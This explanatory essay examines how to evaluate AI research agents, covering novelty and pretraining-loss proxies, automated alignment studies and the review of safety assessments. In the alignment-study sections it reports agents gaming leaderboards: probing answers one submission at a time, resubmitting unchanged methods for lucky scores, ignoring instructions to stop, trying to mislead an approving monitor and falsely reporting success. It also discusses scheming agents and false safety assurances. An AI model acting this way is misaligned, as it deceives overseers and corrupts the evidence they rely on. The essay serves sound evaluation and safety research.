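Novelty is another tempting proxy, because a great discovery often goes well beyond earlier work. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, each starting from five published papers. They represented the meaning of each idea and paper as a list of numbers, and measured the distance between them as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

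The models' ideas were an average distance of 0.322 from their source papers, while later human papers that cited at least one of the same sources were 0.410 away. Ideas in the same research area were also more alike than human papers were, in every field except mathematics. Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but GPT-5.4's ideas were even closer to their sources, at 0.289.

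Tang and Yang also measured how many of the following year's most frequent research keywords appeared in each set of ideas. The results suggest that distance is a poor measure of value:

| Source of ideas | Distance from source papers | Following year's keywords covered |
|---|---|---|
| Later human papers | 0.410 | 36.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| AI Scientist | 0.320 | 32.8% |
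| ResearchAgent | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| A model with a single prompt | 0.265 | 33.1% |

Agent Laboratory, which is instructed to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before", produced the ideas furthest from the source papers, but they covered fewer of the next year's keywords than ideas from a single prompt did. An agent can easily increase this distance by proposing something irrelevant, so distance fails the second condition for a valid proxy. Matching the next year's keywords has a different weakness, because it rewards working on what is about to become popular.

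The study's measure of impact can't detect a hit either. It gives each idea the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers, so an idea that would start a new field gets the same score as a dull idea on the same topic. The study is therefore better evidence that these agents explore narrowly than that their best ideas have little value.

Asking a model to judge novelty has not solved the problem of identifying real discoveries. *MLRC-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of seven machine-learning research competitions, found that models' ratings of agents' methods for innovation did not match how well the methods performed. The best agent closed only 9.3 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the top human score.

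### Progress across a whole company

A company can also measure the combined effect of all its research without deciding which results were hits. One such measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a language model predicts unseen text before its developers train it for particular tasks:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code and argued that AI developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model typically gave the actual next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half.

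Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used these data to look for an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they plotted the results for models since 2022 against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the breakpoint and about 14 per cent a year after it.

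If an agent finds a much better way to train models and the company adopts it, the loss should fall even if nobody recorded the discovery as a hit. Small improvements count too, in proportion to their combined effect. The measure therefore doesn't require setting a threshold for hits or estimating what each one is worth, which are two of the hardest steps in evaluating agents.

But loss also falls when a company uses more computing power or better data. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with computing power it had been unable to use well before. If so, the sudden fall in loss would partly reflect when OpenAI used its discoveries rather than when it made them. This is a guess from public information, but it fits the date of the breakpoint.

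Pretraining loss also misses some discoveries entirely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. SDPO improves that stage, so an agent that invented it would leave the company's pretraining loss unchanged, however valuable the method was.

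Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of model capability kept to their earlier trends while OpenAI's loss data showed an acceleration. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output when they work on a problem.

METR's *Q* (2026) counts public discoveries to look for changes in the rate of discovery around January 2026, whether or not AI contributed to each result. According to the findings quoted in Human Progress' *public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while improvements in program efficiency had not accelerated dramatically. These counts give equal weight to discoveries of very different value and leave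 out whatever companies keep to themselves.

None of these measures can show how much one agent contributed. If a company uses three agents and several hundred researchers to improve the same model, the model's loss reflects all of their work. The company could retrain a small model without one agent's changes and see how much the loss rises. But it would first have to identify those changes, and the aggregate measure was meant to avoid that work. The result could also depend on which other changes the company kept, because two improvements may help only in combination.

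## Judging alignment research that can be scored

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents do some or all of the work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that these agents could study how training carries over to new situations, or how to detect a model that secretly works against its developers.

Some alignment research has a measurable target. Public benchmarks measure how often a model lies under pressure or gives in to a user who is wrong (sycophancy), so an agent can try a training method and soon see whether the score improves. Other alignment tasks lack a clear measure of success, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that agents' work on them will contain errors that reviewers miss. Two 2026 studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the developer of Claude,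 tested agents on measurable problems.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

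If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student reaches 75 per cent with the teacher's labels but would reach 80 per cent with correct ones, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Because the researchers only tuned existing methods, 0.23 is a low estimate of what people could achieve.

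Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over to two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In their technical report, they say this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, but Anthropic calls it the most effective one. If the report is right, the method that scored 0.97 was never tested on the production system.

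Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some abused this by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Others trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. One agent ignored the teacher on mathematics problems and chose the most common answer to each, which was usually right. This also worked on the held-out mathematics problems, so new questions of the same kind would not have exposed it. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new data sets.

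### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), used a stricter set-up. For each of ten failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and its data, and described both in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Runs lasted up to 48 hours.

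The best method for reducing deception, for example, was to ask the target model factual questions in neutral wording, then train it to give the same answers under pressure, such as the promise of a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. Paired examples with true and false statements taught the model to correct only the false ones.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score is

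share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40. If any benchmark fails to improve, the total is zero.

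| Failure | Behaviour measured | Target model | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something it knows is false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
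| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
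| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 before GPU time, less than the $1,200 one researcher earns in eight hours at $150 an hour.

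Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help. When five agents began with five different human ideas, their methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the April study, by contrast, agents did much better when each had a different starting direction.

### The check on general capability

Training can make a model safer by making it less capable overall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. They rejected a method if the 95 per cent interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

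With samples this small, a model can lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The best method for each of the ten failures lowered the instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues note that each drop is within its margin of error. But if training had no effect on instruction following, all ten scores would fall by chance only about one time in 1,000, so the methods very probably do weaken it. The best method against reward hacking, which has the highest score in the table, also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

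### How far the gains carried over

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for two more tests. The first applied the method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held up. The second used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model grades the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the held-out scores, because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

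The gains depended on training against several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others from the usual set, it closed 2 per cent of the gap in one case and widened the gap by 12 per cent in the other. Yet it closed 69 per cent on the held-out benchmark, according to the paper's chart. An evaluator who had checked only the held-out benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the method worked generally.

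In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each had their own benchmark. All three improved their scores, but their best methods had almost no average effect on tests the teams hadn't seen.

### The best method and the typical one

Chen and colleagues compared the best methods with ordinary ones. For each of two failures, they took four methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits on each method. Lower scores are safer.

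| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile, near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method near the median achieved 94 per cent of the winner's improvement on prompt injection, and did at least as well as the winner on deception. So for these two failures, a few exceptional methods do not account for most of the improvement. This may be because the benchmarks stop measuring anything useful beyond a certain score, or because small models can't become much safer with 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues also point out that eight methods are too few to show whether the gains level off.

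The median method is better than a typical first attempt, partly because the ranking leaves out methods that failed the capability check or scored zero. The agents also copied and extended each other's work, so a method in the middle of the leaderboard may contain improvements that an earlier agent found. On average, a team's best score reached about 80 per cent of its final value in the first quarter of the run. No method can close more than 100 per cent of the gap, so this scale could not be used to show that a method's real value was hundreds of times the median.

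Reporting the best of about 150 methods also inflates the score through the winner's curse. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent on four benchmarks of 200 questions each, closing half the gap with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If 150 methods were all this good and their errors were independent, the best would appear to close about 58 per cent of the gap. Noise of this size can't explain the large gains in the study, but it can easily determine which of several good methods ranks first. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) warns that candidates close to a strong baseline often differ by less than the noise.

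The choice between reporting the best result and the average matters even more when comparing the agents with people. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap, averaged over the best methods from several runs, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent, averaged over all six of their ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal at about 68 per cent. The best human proposal also used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method.

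### Resubmitting for a luckier score

After the runs, AI monitors searched the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, for cheating. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), and Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

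The true rate may be higher than 2.4 per cent, because the monitors could find only cheating that left signs in the logs. The rate also varies widely between tasks. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes a run in which a noisy AI judge scored a blog post. All the agents ended up resubmitting nearly the same text until it got a high score, and they continued after the researchers told them to stop. In another run, the agents had the highest possible score almost from the start. They made up harder tests for themselves and produced the group's most useful results.

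Resubmission works because the leaderboard keeps the highest score. Models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval gained in the same way, by keeping their luckiest training runs. Trying 150 different methods has a similar effect even if every agent follows the rules, so catching cheats doesn't remove the problem.

Repeated scoring reduces this inflation. If an evaluator averages nine independent scores for each method, the standard error falls from 3 points to 1, and the 8-point inflation in the earlier example falls to less than 3. An agent also gains much less from a lucky run. To save money, the evaluator can rescore only the leading methods.

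The repeats should include new training runs, because one trained copy may be unusually good. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) selected programs by their average over five scores and compared them with new programs based on the same ideas. The selected programs were still about 0.4 points more accurate, though in one analysis nearly all of the difference came from a single task.

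Repeated scoring on the same test questions can't correct an error that comes from those questions. An evaluator needs fresh questions for that, and should use them only after choosing the winner. If agents see the new scores and keep submitting, the fresh test becomes another target to optimize for.

Telling agents that a hidden test exists has had mixed results. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a paragraph about the hidden data was enough to stop agents from memorising examples. But a commenter on Arcadia Impact's post had told Claude Fable that only a hidden test counted, and the model still used its last 13 submissions to try different random seeds.

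### From a benchmark gain to a safer system

The two studies show that agents can cheaply improve a well-defined measure of alignment in small models, and that much of the improvement can carry over to related tests. Another version of the August paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which reflects this narrower claim. A gain like this would be a hit only if it prevented substantial harm in a system that people use.

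Serious harm may come from failures too rare for these tests to detect. By the rule used earlier for agents with no hits, a model that passes all 200 questions on a benchmark could still fail as many as 1.5 per cent of similar questions. That could mean thousands of failures a day for a widely used model. Some failures are so new or unusual that no benchmark covers them, so agents have no score to improve.

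A higher safety score can also come from a less useful model. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten safety problems together. The highest-scoring submission got 48, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but it failed a check for refusing too many harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions that failed any check, 69 failed this one. Developers can add such checks only for side effects they have thought of.

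A gain may also disappear when developers follow safety training with extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they often do. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive this later training.

Their experiment on a larger Claude model comes closest to a real system. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, using about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent. Because Sonnet 5 chose its data by Petri scores, the 65 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

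Achieving most of an existing result with so little data could save a developer a lot of work. But Anthropic already had a training procedure that scored higher, so the new data would make its released model safer only if adding the data to that procedure improved the results. Testing this would mean training two copies of Opus 4.8, one with the new data and one without, and comparing how often each misbehaves in real use.

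## Judging alignment research that cannot be scored

Some of the most important questions in alignment have no benchmark. A developer may want to know whether a training method would still work on an AI system more capable than people, or whether reassuring experiments are enough to justify releasing a model. Agents can write papers on such questions, but no program can score them, and experts often disagree about them.

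### Is the value heavy-tailed?

Nobody has measured how the value of alignment research is distributed, so the case for a heavy tail depends on how the field advances. On one view, progress requires a few conceptual breakthroughs, and a thousand competent experiments may be worth little without them. Some people hope that an expert AI researcher will simply solve alignment, which would be a very large hit of this kind. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects that hope. On the other view, alignment advances like ordinary science, through many experiments that each settle a small question.

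Supporters of the second view point out that every field struggles to judge its own work. Reviewers can check whether a safety experiment is technically sound, and whether other researchers build on it, about as easily as in other fields. Research on AI control, which asks how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users, started a new subfield, but nobody knows yet whether it will prevent a catastrophe. Only the step from a useful result to a safe system is unusually hard to verify.

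But citations and the returns from inventions suggest that ordinary science has heavy tails too. So the two views disagree less about the tail than about the value of ordinary results (R) and whether anyone would recognise a hit.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith expects a safe superintelligence to require conceptual research, meaning work that neither experiments nor formal methods can check at the time someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because physicists could test it. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major advances in conceptual research.

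A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected on the forum LessWrong that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both figures, but the reader thinks one experiment relied on a false assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith answered that scientists could probably test this explanation once someone suggested it. The reader replied that people can usually verify a gap that an AI points out, but not an AI's claim that nothing is missing.

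Another reader argued that bad ideas survive in philosophy but die out in science, because scientists who oppose them can keep collecting more direct evidence, as geologists did for plate tectonics. If so, a conceptual hit in alignment could go unrecognised for years.

A heavy tail seems likely on either view, but its size is unknown.

### Fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

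The argument starts from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research contains many of them because the most direct experiment, giving a very capable AI system the chance to cause a disaster and watching what it does, is too dangerous. Researchers instead test the system's honesty, probe its internal workings or study weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Even in routine work, such as searching for bad behaviour, an agent has to judge which behaviours to look for, how to construct the scenario and how to interpret what the model does.

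One objection is that scientists in every field rely on indirect evidence and often misjudge it at first. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 work persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues use this example too, but answer that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from such mistakes, because a developer could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

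That answer is convincing for a system that could do irreversible harm on its first release. It is less convincing for today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as the paper acknowledges. The strength of the answer depends largely on whether the errors that matter will show up in weaker systems first.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to be harder to find than human errors. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under study could detect that it is being tested. Agents may also produce more work than people can read carefully, or arguments that no human can follow.

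As evidence, the paper cites developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but not how many errors escape review, because they include only the cases that testers caught.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether AI reviewers notice subtle flaws. They copied experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and added one flaw to each copy, typically changing about 2 per cent of the text. A model then had to pick the sounder version from each pair, which it saw in both orders. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly in both orders for about 78 per cent of the 1,858 pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

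The models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it looked more specific, transparent or conventional. One model favoured a proposal because it disclosed that its data leaked some information about the right answers. An agent that learned to score well with such a reviewer could end up writing proposals like this.

The 78 per cent is hard to translate into a rate for real research. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models found easy, and their human validators considered only about 86 per cent of the pairs valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100 per cent. But comparing two versions is easier than noticing a flaw with nothing to compare it to.

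Carlsmith sees some reason for hope in commercial incentives. Cheating and flattery by agents are also problems for companies that want agents to write software or discover drugs, so those companies will try hard to fix them. But he adds that a company can repeat a failed training run, whereas there may be no second try after an error in a safety assessment.

### Errors that agents share

Several agents checking each other's work can all miss the same error, because copies of one model share its blind spots and different models' blind spots overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

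*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap for a pair of models by asking each the same question several times:

correlated failure = pairs of answers with the same error / pairs with at least one error

Suppose each model answers five times, which gives 25 pairs. If one model gives a particular wrong answer three times and the other gives it twice, 6 pairs share the error and 19 contain at least one error. The measure is then 32 per cent.

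Some of this agreement may be harmless. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. Shared training biases could explain this, but so could faults in the questions. If an answer key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. This might also partly explain why more accurate models appear more correlated.

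Human researchers also share biases, as the belief in the aether shows, so agents differ from people here only in degree. The size of the difference in alignment research is unknown, because these measurements need questions with known answers.

### From ten papers to one assessment

People can reach a wrong assessment even if every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how agents behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

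As a hypothetical example, suppose ten papers each report one test, which a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. Before the tests, people consider the agent equally likely to be safe or scheming. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

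Now suppose the shared theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. After ten passes,

probability of scheming = (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave the probability at 9 per cent, but one test that did not depend on the theory would lower it to about 5 per cent.

Specialists in other kinds of safety assessment use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. But someone first has to notice any shared assumptions. A group of papers can also be dependent even if no two of them are related. And a new ability in the next agent could undermine many papers at once.

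The argument as a whole makes false confidence plausible but includes no estimate of how often it would occur. An evaluator needs that estimate to decide whether an agent is worth using.

### The second tail

A false assurance is a research result that wrongly leads people to believe an AI system is safe. It can do far more harm than an ordinary failure, so the distribution of outcomes has a second tail, made up of rare large losses.

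Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is a hit worth 100, 1 in 1,000 produces a false assurance that costs 2,000, and the rest are worth nothing. Then

mean payoff = 0.01 × 100 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1

The agent does more harm than good. Yet a campaign of 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one hit and a 74 per cent chance of containing no false assurance. About 70 per cent of campaigns have both a hit and no false assurance, and in those the agent's average value appears to be about 1 per attempt. Finding hits therefore does not show that an agent is worth using.

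A longer campaign would help, but it would be expensive. This agent would break even at a rate of one false assurance per 2,000 attempts. An evaluator would need about 6,000 attempts without a false assurance to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower, by the 3/n rule for events that have not yet occurred.

Even then, the evaluator would have to recognise a false assurance, which at first looks like a hit. In 1,000 attempts, people would see about eleven apparent hits, ten of them real. If they acted on all eleven, the average value of each would be −91. A wrong safety result can do harm because people believe it, whereas most wrong proofs waste a specialist's time.

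If a check accepts every hit and catches more than half of the false assurances, the agent becomes worth using, leaving aside the resources the check uses. If it catches 90 per cent of them, the mean payoff rises to +0.8. The real payoffs and rates are unknown, but the example shows why an evaluator has to estimate the rate of undetected errors as well as the hit rate.

### Judging the output or the process

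Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader could evaluate a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by looking at its writers' reputation and the review it went through. Most judgements combine the two. For example, a detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented it, but the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

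When hits are rare, judging an agent's process gives an evaluator more data than counting its hits. A campaign of 300 attempts may contain only three hits, but the evaluator can check in all 300 whether the agent reported its failed runs, tested other explanations and stated its assumptions. These habits are only proxies for good research, though, and an agent can learn to display them.

Carlsmith suggests two further sources of evidence about the process. Researchers can study how an agent's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can judge to tasks they can't. For example, they could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones whose answers they know, and use the result to predict how it will do on even harder ones. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do.

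Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such predictions will be reliable for fuzzy tasks. An agent may learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests without learning to design a test that reveals a dishonest model. Training on those tests may not help if they don't measure honesty well. Nobody can measure how well the skill carries over to designing tests without some way to judge that harder task. It would also be hard to tell an agent that deliberately withheld its best ideas from one that was unlucky.

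### Starting with work that people can check

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check. He sorts research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a metric improves | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding that training on insecure code makes a model misbehave more widely |
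| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding which threats a safety assessment must cover |

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* recommends that agents take over safety procedures that people have designed, but is much more sceptical about automating research itself, including the choice of ideas.

Carlsmith's plan then uses agents that can do experimental work to help test ways of judging conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a debate between two AI systems helps people find them.

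This plan assumes that people can agree on what makes a good argument even when they disagree about the conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues make the same assumption in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025). They rated 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other fields, and tested whether language models gave similar ratings.

One position in the data set is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection because that premise only reports a belief, and the moral claim enters with the second premise. Three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

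Better models were generally better judges. GPT-5 scored 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings, on an error measure that counts wrongly ordered pairs of critiques and weights bigger mistakes more heavily. But extra reasoning before answering hardly helped. In ten comparisons of a model with and without it, the error fell in six and rose in three, always slightly. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to this task.

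These models date from 2025 or earlier, and one person supplied most of the ratings. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that success on checkable work will automatically extend to conceptual work. Carlsmith's plan looks more promising for judging a written argument than for noticing what a safety assessment leaves out.

### Independent replication

Repeating an experiment can expose lucky runs, coding errors and invented data. It is also practical when apparent hits are rare. In the two-tail example, a developer would have to replicate only about eleven results per 1,000 attempts.

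But an exact repetition doesn't test an assumption it shares with the original experiment. In the neurotransmitter example, repeating the measurements would give the same two figures every time, although one may not measure reabsorption at all. A replication is more informative if the second team sees only the claim and designs its own test, preferably with a different model and method.

### Planted errors

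An evaluator can plant errors to measure how well a review process catches them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, added 100 errors to ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI review systems. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71. If false assurances occurred once in 1,000 attempts, collecting 100 of them without planting any would take about 100,000 attempts.

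*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test on papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The two best reviewers caught 61 to 81 per cent of the planted errors, while two open-weight models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3 per cent. A developer can therefore use planted errors to identify a nearly useless reviewer before relying on it.

An evaluator needs to know the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate, but Litvak did not measure it. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, or about seven comments per error. Some of the other comments may identify real faults in the original papers, but a person would have to check them.

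Planted errors also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Litvak's first set of errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, and making the test harder required deleting information as well as adding mistakes. Every system missed the same seven of the final 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. One was the removal of a paper's statement that it had reported every measure and exclusion. This matches the concern that nobody can verify an AI's statement that nothing is missing. A false assurance could easily depend on an omission, such as a kind of failure that no experiment tested.

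Bowkis and colleagues propose a more demanding version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with agents' help. This would test reviewers on errors chosen to be hard to find, but it would still not test them on errors that neither team can recognise.

### Diverse reviewers

Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, but the repeats found no additional errors. Combining all the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, so running different models is much more useful than rerunning one.

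The eleven systems still missed many of the same errors. If they had missed errors independently at their measured rates, only about 1 in 6,500 errors would have gone undetected by all eleven. In fact, 7 in 100 did. Some errors are harder to catch than others, and several of the systems were versions of the same model. An evaluator who treated eleven approvals as eleven independent votes would therefore be far too confident.

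A panel may gain more from a reviewer that catches errors the others miss than from one that ranks higher on its own. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, ranked sixth with 57 errors caught, but it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. It also cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. A developer can use planted errors to measure what each reviewer adds. The panel should also include people and programs that check the code and data, since reviewers who read only the text may all miss what it leaves out.

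### Limits on relying on one result

A developer can also reduce the harm done by a wrong result. It could refuse to let a release depend on any single result or untested assumption, and release a model to a few closely monitored users first. Suppose these rules reduced the harm of a false assurance from 2,000 to 500, but the delay reduced the value of a hit from 100 to 80. The mean payoff in the two-tail example would rise from −1 to +0.3.

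Unlike planted errors, these limits can protect against mistakes nobody imagined, but only if the harm becomes visible while people can still reverse it. A model that behaved well until it had more power could pass through every stage of a gradual release.

Requiring more evidence also makes the evidence harder to combine. An agent could select a few key papers for people to study, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would indicate how much information the new studies preserve. People could check a few studies more carefully than thousands, but a faithful condensation would also reproduce any error that the original studies share.
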